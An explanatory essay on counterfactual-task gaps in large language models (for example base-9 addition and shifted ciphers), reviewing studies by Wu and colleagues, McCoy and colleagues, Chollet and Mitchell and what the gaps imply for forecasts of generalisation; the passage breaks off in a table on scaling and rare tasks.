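# What counterfactual-task gaps imply for forecasts of AI capability and for behaviour in unfamiliar settings

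## What a counterfactual task is and how the gap is measured

In research on large language models (programs trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude), a counterfactual task is a familiar task with one of its usual conditions changed. For example, addition in base 9 is a counterfactual version of addition, because most of the arithmetic in a model's training text is in base 10, the ordinary decimal system. Models have often done much worse on counterfactual versions than on the ordinary ones. This drop is evidence about how general the models' abilities are, and therefore about what to expect of their successors. It also raises the question of whether dispositions that developers train into models, such as refusing harmful requests, will hold in situations that the training did not cover.

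In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, and no column carries. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. The units add up to nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The tens are then 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1 again, and the answer is 100. Converting to decimal confirms this, because 27 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, or 9², which is written as 100 in base 9. Someone who can add in columns needs only one new fact to get this answer, that columns carry at nine, but having memorised that 27 + 62 is 89 doesn't help.

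### Tasks, conditions and the gap

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, turned this contrast into a test. They write a task as a function f_w : X → Y, which maps an input x to the correct output y under a "world model" w. A world model here is the set of conditions under which someone works out the answer, such as the number base in arithmetic, the numbering of list positions in a programming language, or the starting squares in chess. For addition with the input (27, 62), f_w gives 89 when w is base 10 and 100 when w is base 9. The default condition is the w that applies to most instances of the task in training text. A counterfactual task keeps f, the general procedure, and changes w.

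The model's own answer is h(f, w, x). The researchers put two things into the prompt, a description of the task with its input and a description of the conditions, and h is the output to which the model then gives the highest probability:

h(f, w, x) = argmax over y′ of P(y′ | prompt for f and x, prompt for w)

Accuracy under w is the share of inputs on which h(f, w, x) equals f_w(x). The counterfactual gap is accuracy under the default condition minus accuracy under the changed one. If a model gets 98 per cent of its sums right in base 10 and 39 per cent in base 9, the gap is 59 percentage points. The term has come into common use more recently. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), a test of question answering over databases with altered entries, defines "counterfactual gap" as the drop in accuracy between matched questions.

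Ordinary benchmarks vary the input x and keep the task's conditions w fixed. For example, a model that saw 27 + 62 in training is tested on 48 + 35. A well-known weakness of this design is that training text drawn from a large part of the web may contain the test items or near copies of them. Changing w instead tests whether the model's skill at the task carries over to different conditions. In the published version of *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) stress that they were not looking for conditions outside human experience or absent from the training text. Base-9 addition, for example, is in plenty of textbooks but is much rarer than decimal addition.

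"Out-of-distribution" means that test data differ from training data, but the term is of little use until someone specifies how they differ. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of several hundred such tests, splits the probability of an input and its correct output into the probability of the input, p(x), and the probability of the output given that input, p(y | x). In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule from input to output stays the same. In a label shift, the same inputs have different correct outputs. A bare "27 + 62" with 100 as the required answer would be a label shift, and an unfair test, because the prompt would not specify the base. If the prompt is "base 9, 27 + 62", the base is part of the input and the correct answer is the same in training and testing, so only the frequency of such prompts can differ. That is a covariate shift, or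 hardly a shift at all if the training text contains many base-9 sums. Outsiders cannot check, because the companies do not publish their training data, and the survey calls this kind of unverified difference an "assumed shift". A counterfactual task is therefore out-of-distribution only in the modest sense that its condition is presumably rarer in training text than the default.

In Judea Pearl's causal theory, a counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular past case, given what we observed, if one thing had been different. To answer it, we infer the hidden facts of that case, change the action or input while keeping those facts fixed, and predict the result. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many tests called counterfactual, including the one by Wu and colleagues, leave nothing hidden to infer. The prompt states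 the changed condition and the model works forward from it, which Pearl would call an intervention. Vashishtha and colleagues found that the accuracy of models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 25 to 40 per cent when a question also required inferring hidden facts. Good results on base-9 addition would therefore not support any claim about how well a model reasons about what might have been.

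### The eleven tasks

Wu and colleagues built counterfactual versions of eleven tasks. For each they also wrote a comprehension check, a simpler question about the changed condition.

| Task | Default condition | Changed condition | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 | Give the number after a given one |
| Running Python code | List positions count from 0 | They count from 1 | Pick items out of short strings |
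| Writing Python code | As above | As above | Shared with the task above |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order | The five other orders of subject, verb and object | Put three-word sentences back into English order |
| Logical deduction | Premises that fit common sense | Premises rewritten to violate it | Choose which premise holds, original or rewritten |
| Locating objects in a room | A conventional set of compass axes | Axes swapped, rotated or permuted | Give coordinates for the four directions |
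| Drawing objects by writing code | Upright | Upside down, or turned by 90 or 180 degrees | Add a line at the top and turn it too |
| Guitar and ukulele chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Name the first notes on each string |
| Recalling a note of a famous melody | C major | Other keys | Name a note of the scale |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Give the pieces' starting squares |
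| The card game SET | Each attribute all alike or all different | For number, two alike and one different | Judge whether three cards form a valid set |

Most of these conditions also occur outside the experiments. The programming languages MATLAB and R index from 1, guitarists retune their strings for effect, and the chess set-up occurs in the variant Chess 960.

The researchers tested four models: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI in their March 2023 versions, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. All four were closed products whose size and training data the researchers did not know. They also tried open models but dropped them, because those models followed instructions too poorly for the researchers to extract answers from their output. On nearly every task, they prompted each model both with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step", which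 leads a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The results describe systems from early 2023, none of which was a reasoning model in the later sense, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

For each base in the arithmetic test, the researchers drew 1,000 sums, and outside base 10 they kept only sums whose written answer differs from the decimal one. A model that ignored the instruction and added in decimal would therefore score zero, so any success in base 9 reflects some command of base 9. The filter also means that every sum in bases 8 and 9 has at least one carry, while some decimal sums have none. This difference cannot explain much of the gap between decimal and the other bases, because GPT-4 made almost no mistakes in decimal, where most two-digit sums carry anyway.

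### Why the comprehension check is there

A model might fail in base 9 because it cannot add in that base or because it ignored the words "base 9". Only the first failure concerns the procedure of addition. The check is meant to separate the two. It pairs the main task's description of the changed condition with a question g_w that is much easier than f_w but still has different answers under the two conditions. For example, the number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10.

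For each base, the researchers asked 200 such questions, 100 about numbers ending in the highest digit, where the next number requires a carry, and 100 about numbers ending in 0, where it does not. The second set has the same answers in every base, so a model that always counted in decimal would score about 50 per cent on the base-9 check. GPT-4 scored 90.0 per cent in base 9 and 91.0 in base 11. Claude scored 47.5 and 41.0, no better than a model that ignored the base, and PaLM-2 scored 53.5 in base 9. Those two models could therefore have a gap on the main task because they failed to understand which base to use. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this confound, but they add that a drop from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy is still strong evidence that a skill is tied to the default condition, and that passing the check in base 10 while failing it in other bases is also a sign of this. Because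 GPT-4 did well on the check, its results are clearer evidence of whether a model has a general procedure.

The drawing task has the most vivid examples of a model passing the check but failing the task. GPT-4 was asked to draw a house upside down and, as the check, to add a line at the top of the canvas and flip it the same way. It put the line in the right place but drew the house upright.

### What the models scored

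The following figures are for GPT-4 with step-by-step prompts.

| Task and changed condition | Default (%) | Counterfactual (%) | Gap (points) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 90.0 |
| Running code, positions from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 | 90.9 |
| Chess, knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 34.2 | 100.0 |
| Deduction, premises against common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 16.1 | 97.4 |

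The other models did worse in arithmetic. With the same prompts, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 99.0 per cent in base 10 to 9.8 per cent in base 9, and Claude's fell from 98.7 to 0.9 per cent.

A raw percentage means different things in different rows. In chess, half of the 400 openings were legal only on the normal board and half only on the altered one, so guessing would score 50 per cent and always applying the normal board would score zero. GPT-4's 53.6 per cent looks like guessing or switching between the two boards, rather than consistently using either. In arithmetic, a model that kept to the usual condition would also score zero, so 38.6 per cent is a substantial success as well as a large shortfall. Across the whole set, Wu and colleagues found that the models did better than chance on most tasks under the changed conditions, and concluded that they had some abstract competence, meaning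 skill at a general procedure that works whatever the condition. The models also did consistently worse than under the default, which the researchers attribute to "overfitting", or default-specific competence, meaning skill that works under the usual condition and does not carry over.

Step-by-step prompts narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. They raised GPT-4's score from 23.4 to 38.6 per cent in base 9 and from 21.0 to 61.0 per cent in the altered card game, but lowered it from 82.3 to 60.2 per cent in base 8. On the task of locating objects, the default score rose from 79.0 to 98.0 per cent while the score with east and west swapped fell from 29.0 to 23.0 per cent, which widened the gap. A measured gap therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

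### What makes the gap larger or smaller

The gap was smaller when the changed condition was more common. With plain prompts, GPT-4 scored 82.3 and 63.0 per cent in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, but 23.4 and 38.4 per cent in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Among the altered guitar tunings, it did best with "drop D", a popular alternative. These results suggest that task frequency, or how often a task or a variant of it occurs in training data, matters more than whether the task is default or counterfactual. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer frequency from general knowledge of what people write.

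Wu and colleagues argue that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition from its many decimal examples and apply it wherever asked, as a physicist can use mathematics to predict events in a universe unlike our own. On this view, the dependence of a model's performance on how often it has seen similar examples needs explaining, though one might object that any learner does better on what it has practised more. They grant that the gap resembles the familiar drop in performance between training and test data.

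Distance from the default also mattered, though less regularly. On the guitar task with plain prompts, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 47.5 per cent in standard tuning to 11.7 and 18.3 per cent in two tunings that moved one string by one note, 7.5 per cent when one string moved by two notes, and 1.7 per cent when two strings were altered. In arithmetic, how common a base is mattered more than its distance from base 10, since bases 9 and 11 are the closest but produced the worst results. The deduction task allowed a further test using only the original problems. All four models tended to be right more often when they rated more of the premises as true in the real world, although the truth of a premise does not affect what follows from it.

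Default and counterfactual scores mostly rose and fell together. Models that were stronger under the default conditions were usually stronger under the changed ones, and chords that GPT-4 found hard in standard tuning were also hard for it in altered tunings. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks are still useful indicators, and that "reasoning" and "reciting" can coexist in one model to varying degrees. Longer sums show this mixture, they argue, because added length should lower accuracy when a model computes its answers but hardly affect answers it has stored. As GPT-4 went from two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98.2 to 83.4 per cent in base 10 and from 56.5 to 8.9 per cent in base 11. The locating task was an exception to the overall pattern, since GPT-4 had the best default score but lost the most, falling to 9.0 per cent when the axes were rotated by 180 degrees,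 while PaLM-2 rose from 84.0 to 91.0 per cent under the same rotation.

The researchers gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, each a sum in the relevant base with its carries written out.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
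| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

In base 8, one example nearly closed the gap and 16 closed it entirely, but a gap of 11 to 13 points remained in the other three bases. A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16. The researchers suggest this may be because only these two bases use letters as digits. They describe the gains as levelling off and think more examples would probably not close the gap. This fits base 9, which gained only 2.6 points when the number of examples rose from 8 to 16, but it fits base 11 less well, where accuracy was still rising and the same step added 7.3 points. The experiment shows that a longer prompt can remove much of the original shortfall without any change to the model. In base 9, it raised accuracy from 39 to 88 per cent.

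### What the researchers concede

A gap is evidence of competence specific to the default version only if the two versions of the task are about equally hard, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the number bases with this in mind, but say they could not guarantee equal difficulty or even define an objective measure of it. Base 11 requires one more digit symbol, and sums in base 9 have, on average, slightly more digits than the same quantities in base 10. A musician asked for the fourth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues reply that relying on the usual key in this way may itself be a sign of competence tied to that key. Whether extra difficulty explains more of the gap than they allow is disputed.

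Other weaknesses would make the measured gap too small. Rotated drawings and altered tunings surely exist somewhere in the training text, so conditions that a model had never met might produce a larger drop. Some variants also allow a shortcut. Suppose a model has memorised a logic problem about dogs, and the rewritten version replaces "dogs" with "headphones". The model could change the word back and recall the stored answer without reasoning from the strange premises. Wu and colleagues found no good way to prevent this in the deduction task and suspect that it partly explains the high scores there. The comprehension checks also have limits. The check for the programming task is itself a small exercise in running code, so a low score could reflect poor programming rather than a misunderstood instruction.

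The researchers did not compare the models with people. They hypothesize that people might also make mistakes under unfamiliar conditions and a time limit, but would succeed given time to think and revise, because they have the underlying competence. They also note that one could question whether their tests gave the models a comparable chance to think and revise.

### From a gap to a forecast

Forecasting from a table of accuracies takes several inferences. The first is that the gap shows a model's skill to be partly specific to the default version of a task. The second is that this limits the model's general capability, and perhaps that of its successors. The third is that the limit will make the model behave unreliably in new settings, which is sometimes taken to include its safety behaviour. Wu himself made some of these inferences when he told MIT News in July 2024 that AI "must reliably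 handle diverse scenarios, whether familiar or not". The article, *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated*, went further than the study. Its phrase "a lack of generalizable addition ability" is hard to reconcile with a model that reaches 88 per cent in base 9 after 16 examples.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines arguments of this kind. The measurement theorist Michael Kane notes that a series of inferences is only as strong as its weakest one, but Reynolds first asks whether the inferences connect at all. Evidence for each of two inferences supports the two together only if the second starts from what the first concludes. To check this, Reynolds proposes comparing them on five points: the system under study, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Two studies can both concern "legal reasoning"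 and match on none of these points. The phrase "unfamiliar settings" can hide the same kind of mismatch here.

We can't infer from the gap that a model's competence is specific to the default version if the model fails on an auxiliary demand, something extra that the changed version requires, such as counting list positions or writing letters for digits. We also can't infer this if the model didn't understand the changed condition, as Claude's results on the check suggest for base 9.

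Even if the competence really is default-specific, conclusions about general capability may not follow. The evidence comes from short exercises given to four early-2023 models that had no tools and no training in extended reasoning. Forecasts concern later systems, often agents that work over many steps and can run a program to do their arithmetic. A gap in one generation of models may not persist in the next. *The Table Says Otherwise* reports that stronger models have a smaller gap on its database questions, though they still have one.

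The inference from counterfactual-task gaps to behaviour is the least direct, because the eleven tasks Wu and colleagues used measured only correctness. None tested dispositions such as refusing a dangerous request, telling the truth under pressure or keeping within authorised limits. A model may have the ability to act well in an unfamiliar setting without the inclination, or the reverse, so its accuracy at base-9 addition doesn't establish whether it would refuse a harmful request in a format its safety training never covered.

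## The view that the gap shows a lasting limit on generality

Some researchers take the counterfactual gap as a sign of a limit that more training of the same kind will not remove. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, stated the underlying worry in autumn 2025: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the remark in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review. People who hold this view start from how developers train language models, and expect such training to produce the gap. They rarely argue from base-9 addition alone.

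### The argument in steps

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, so training strengthens any procedure that predicts common text well.
2. Most text about a task assumes the usual conditions, so a procedure that works only under those conditions often predicts about as well as a general one.
3. A high score under the default condition is therefore compatible with either kind of procedure, and does not show abstract competence.
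4. Default scores therefore overstate how well a model will do where conditions are new.

The third step is hard to dispute. GPT-4's 98 per cent accuracy in decimal addition was consistent with both a general procedure and a decimal-only one, and researchers needed the base-9 sums to tell them apart. The second step depends on the word "often". A procedure for adding in any base is barely longer than one for adding in base 10, and it also predicts the text of the rare pages about base 9, so training might favour it once a model has seen enough of them. Experiments have to establish whether a given model has ended up with the narrow procedure, so the fourth step needs a measured gap as well as an argument about training.

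These four steps do not imply that the limit will last. That conclusion needs a fifth step, which is that more training of the same kind exposes a model to more conditions but does not make its procedures more general. Wu and colleagues do not claim this, and they leave to future work the question of whether models trained on more text would perform better.

### Predicting failures from the training objective

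In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that one can predict where a system will fail from the problem it developed to solve. They take the idea from biology and cognitive science. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that must find the thousands of seeds it stores each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on stored food. Language models developed to solve autoregression, which means predicting each next word from the words before it, on Internet text. Their weaknesses should therefore depend on the statistics of that text, even in tasks where probability has no bearing on the right answer.

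Their first prediction was that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones. One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Anyone who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2, but people write about some shifts far more than others. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious one for explaining the idea. In a large sample of web text, the researchers found a shift of 13 about 60 times as often as a shift of 2.

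They gave GPT-4 the same 100 ordinary sentences encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts, told it which shift applied and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2 per cent with a shift of 2 and less than 3 per cent with each of the remaining shifts. Difficulty cannot explain this, since a shift of 13 takes more counting than a shift of 2. Frequency does not fully explain it either, because a shift of 13 was the most common in the researchers' sample of text, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample.

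Simple arithmetic gave a similar result. GPT-4 was right 33 per cent of the time when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It sorted words alphabetically with 80 per cent accuracy and in reverse with 32 per cent. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Ascending and descending numerical order appear about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on the first and 80 per cent on the second, so sorting in reverse was not hard in itself. All these scores come from an older model, from June 2023, which answered at once, without written working.

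McCoy and colleagues regard Wu and colleagues' result as a special case of their own. In their tests, frequency mattered even when no version of a task was the default, as with the variants of Pig Latin. They also counted how often some of the variants occur in web text, whereas Wu and colleagues had to rely on general knowledge.

Their other main prediction was that models would do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even on a task with exactly one right answer. To test this, they kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary news sentences, but only 13 per cent of sentences in which they had swapped some words and shuffled the order. When they altered a single word, GPT-4 tended to put the more likely word back. For example, it replaced "owl" with "own" in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?"

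Bayes' rule, which relates a probability to the evidence for it, shows why this could happen:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, the coded text fits only one sentence, so P(input | output) is zero for every wrong answer and the general probability of a sentence, P(output), should not matter. A trained network's estimates are rarely that extreme. Suppose it gives the coded text a probability of 0.9 if the sentence ends in "owl" and 0.1 if it ends in "own", but the sentence with "own" is a thousand times as probable in general. Multiplying the two probabilities for each sentence gives a ratio of 100 to 0.9 in favour of "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

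The two effects have different consequences for unfamiliar settings. Extra practice on a rare task should reduce the effect of task frequency, but the effect of output probability can persist even in a well-practised task when the correct answer is improbable as text. A counterfactual task may involve both effects, because changing a condition often makes the correct answer less probable. The researchers separated them in the arithmetic test by choosing inputs for which both formulas had the same answers. GPT-4 still scored 44 per cent on the common formula and zero on the rare one.

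McCoy and colleagues predict that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them, and they expected better prompts and larger models to raise the scores. Step-by-step prompts did help with decoding, though shifts of 1 and 3 remained easier than a shift of 2. Their analysis covers only training on next-word prediction. They set aside the later training to follow instructions, conjecturing that it shapes the model less because it is much shorter. That conjecture is less safe for reasoning models, which go through further training with a different objective. The group later repeated its tests on one of these models, OpenAI's o1.

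Comparing GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 gives some support to the fifth step of the argument. GPT-3.5 decoded 21 per cent of sentences with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. GPT-4 could also decode sentences with the next two most common shifts, but almost none with the other 22. This pattern would be expected if progress consisted of adding familiar cases, although two models and one family of ciphers are limited evidence for a law about training.

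### Whether the result is trivial

Wu and colleagues consider the objection that this finding is trivial, since practice improves any learner and models have practised common tasks the most. They reply that an ideal learner would turn many decimal examples into a general concept of addition. They accept that procedures specific to one version of a task are no drawback when the task is familiar. They are interested in the altered versions mainly as a measure of how general a model's skill is.

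If a student could decode a cipher with shifts of 1 and 3 but hardly ever with a shift of 2, a teacher would conclude that the student had not grasped how the cipher works. Some drop in the model's performance is unsurprising, but a fall from 76 to 2 per cent between neighbouring versions of one procedure is evidence about how the model was solving the task.

People do not meet the standard of an ideal learner either. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments in which people did better on a task they had practised than on a similar new one, and another in which bilingual people solved mathematical problems better in the language they had learned to solve them in. They expect people to be less sensitive to such changes than models are, but neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested people on the items they gave the models. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did compare people with models, using letter puzzles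 with altered alphabets.

So the reply shows that the gap is worth measuring, but not that it will last. If models do badly on rare tasks because their training included few examples of them, developers can add more examples or generate them. Someone who believes in a lasting limit has to explain why that would not be enough.

### Why wider coverage might not add generality

The best-developed explanation comes from François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or training data. We take a strong human chess player to be intelligent because people aren't born knowing chess and must use a general ability to learn it. A chess program may play well without that ability.

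His example is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses to them. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, such a table could play any video game well. Adding entries makes it more skilful but no better at handling situations they do not cover, because its ability to generalise is fixed by the rule for judging similarity, which stays the same.

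Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, or "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Priors are what the system has at the start. Leaving out the weights for how much we value each task, the contribution of a task to a system's intelligence is the expected value of

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors and experience include only information relevant to the task. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of a good solution that one would still have to work out, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles all the training cases perfectly.

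Suppose two models reach the same accuracy in base 9, but one needed only an explanation of number bases and three examples, while the other needed a hundred thousand worked sums. The second model's score has a larger denominator because it used more information. Its numerator is probably smaller too, because a program that handles all those training sums is already close to a full solution, which leaves little to generalise. More coverage therefore raises skill but can lower measured intelligence. A language model's original training counts in the denominator whether we treat it as experience or as part of the model's priors.

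Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Addition in base 9 is so close to ordinary addition that it requires little more than local generalisation. Failure at it would therefore suggest that a model lacks the broader kinds too, but success would be only weak evidence that it has them.

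In 2019, Chollet placed deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, at the local level of generalisation. He allowed that later work might show stronger generalisation, provided that researchers measured it directly instead of inferring it from high skill. He was still sceptical in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the annual competition built around his puzzle benchmark, describes AI reasoning as "fundamentally constrained by knowledge coverage", but it also states that models can reliably automate tasks where coverage is sufficient and the system can check its results.

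That concession matters for forecasting because Chollet's definition lets us classify a skill that came from massive coverage, but not predict how far coverage can reach. A model could score poorly on his measure and still do most of the work that people give it. The limit would show only in situations that training had not covered, and its practical importance would depend on how often those arise. Chollet himself says that measuring skill is perfectly adequate when we only want a known task done.

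Others question the definition. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that developers cannot easily satisfy the definition by adding training data, but warns that a benchmark built on it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Models have since improved greatly on Chollet's puzzles, so his supporters and critics now have to argue about what that improvement means.

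### Mitchell's case from uneven performance

Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, reaches a similar position from the pattern of models' successes and failures, which she describes with the recently coined term "jagged intelligence". In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but a language model may solve advanced mathematical problems and then fail at an elementary one, or answer a question correctly and fail when someone rewords it. Mitchell writes that such failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed".

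One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks some kiwis on three days, and on the last day "5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the fruit doesn't affect the count, but all the models tested did substantially worse on problems altered this way. This weakness differs from the counterfactual gap because the rules of arithmetic stay the same and only a distraction is added. It still supports the more general claim that accuracy on standard problems overstates how robust a skill is.

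In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 NeurIPS lecture, Mitchell lists ways in which a model can score well without the ability a test is meant to measure. The questions may have been in its training data. It may combine answers to similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval", or exploit an accidental pattern in the test. Her group asked reasoning models to solve simple grid puzzles and state the rule they had used. When the models' solutions were correct, their stated rule was the intended one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. Mitchell recommends the kind of experiment psychologists use with infants and animals, with controls for other explanations and new variations on each problem.

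Her explanation of the unevenness is more speculative than her account of testing. She writes that it "arguably" results from intrinsic limitations of language models, and contrasts them with people, who have bodies, act on the world out of curiosity and care about what happens. These are real differences in how people and models learn, but the essay offers no experiment that connects them to failures under changed conditions, and a different way of learning might still lead to general ability. Failures could also persist while becoming rarer. She concludes that scores on fixed tasks have been a poor guide to performance in real work, where people must see how tasks fit together and adapt as circumstances change. That conclusion does not depend on her explanation of the unevenness.

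### Three versions and what each predicts

These writers are all suspicious of high scores, but they hold three versions of the view.

| Version | Claim | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Default scores overstate how general a model's ability is | The model does worse on altered versions of equal difficulty | No gap on a wide range of new alterations |
| Middle | Unfamiliar conditions will stay less reliable than familiar ones | Error rates stay higher under rare conditions in each new generation, even if all error rates fall | Error rates that converge, including under conditions that developers did not train for |
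| Strong | This kind of training cannot produce general ability | Some kinds of task that people learn quickly stay out of reach, however much training grows | A model trained this way that learns new tasks as widely and efficiently as people do |

The original results of Wu and colleagues support the weak version for the models they tested. McCoy and colleagues lean towards the middle version because they suspect that larger models will improve but still be influenced by their training objective. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning state the strong version most plainly in a 2022 essay, which Mitchell quotes: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Mitchell's own evidence is relevant to the weak and middle versions, though her remarks about bodies and curiosity show sympathy for the strong one.

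Evidence for a weaker version of this view does not automatically support a stronger one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar in people. If so, even a very capable system will sometimes fail at something obvious, and such errors alone do not show that it lacks general intelligence. They also caution that an excellent result on one type of task does not justify assuming broad ability.

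A fair test of the middle version would report the ratio of error rates as well as the counterfactual gap. Suppose a future model scores 99.9 per cent under the default condition and 99.0 per cent under a changed one. The gap has shrunk to 0.9 points, but the model makes ten times as many errors under the changed condition, which would matter to someone deciding whether to rely on it for a million unfamiliar cases. The test would also need problems hard enough that the model still makes mistakes under the default condition. The default and changed problems must be about equally difficult, or the higher error rate may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity.

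The strong version is the hardest to test, because "this kind of training" can mean several things. LeCun and Browning wrote about systems trained on language alone, while developers now add training on problems with checkable answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. No training text could have contained the solution, so the result refutes any claim that such models can only repeat stored answers. It does not refute LeCun and Browning's claim as worded, because reasoning models are trained on more than language. Chollet's supporters can still reply that mathematics has ample training text and reliable ways to check an answer.

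The strong version can be tested only if its defender specifies both the training and the tasks in advance. An interview about ARC Prize in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* proposes that AI is general once nobody can find problems that people can do and AI cannot. This criterion is too lenient a test of the strong version, because a single odd failure would keep that version from being refuted, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel give good reason to expect odd failures even in a system with general intelligence. A better test would fix a broad sample of new tasks, give people and models the same instructions and practice, and compare how many tasks each learns and how much practice they need.

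## The view that the gap shrinks as models improve

The progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on shift ciphers also fits the more hopeful view that counterfactual gaps are temporary. On this view, models learn the variants of a task roughly in order of how common they are, and the gap reflects how many of them a given model has learned so far. Models would then learn base 9 arithmetic later than base 10, and a gap measured in 2023 would not necessarily hold for later models.

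This view is justified only if there is a reason why models learn rare variants later than common ones, and why a better model learns them when a weaker one trained on more of the same text does not. Recent work on the effects of model size explains both.

### Why rare tasks come later

A standard formula describes how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as the model and its training data grow:

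L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text, and L₀ is the error that no model could remove. With unlimited text the last term vanishes, but A/N^α stays. More text therefore cannot bring a small model's error below L₀ + A/N^α, while a large enough model can get below that level with a limited amount of text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, infer that the larger model learns some part of the training text that the smaller one does not. They grant that the formula may fail in the limit, so they use it only as motivation and then try to identify that part.

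They start with a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which a network with room for a fixed number of features learns a mixture of tasks. A feature is a direction in the input that helps to predict the right answers. Each has a utility:

u = task frequency × the feature's contribution to its task

Huang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest total error keeps the features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

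Suppose a common task makes up 92 per cent of the training examples and a rare one 8 per cent. Each task has four features, which contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16.

| Rank | Feature | Frequency × contribution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.92 × 1 | 0.920 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.92 × 1/4 | 0.230 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.92 × 1/9 | 0.102 |
| 4 | Rare task, first | 0.08 × 1 | 0.080 |
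| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.92 × 1/16 | 0.058 |
| 6 | Rare task, second | 0.08 × 1/4 | 0.020 |
| 7 | Rare task, third | 0.08 × 1/9 | 0.009 |
| 8 | Rare task, fourth | 0.08 × 1/16 | 0.005 |

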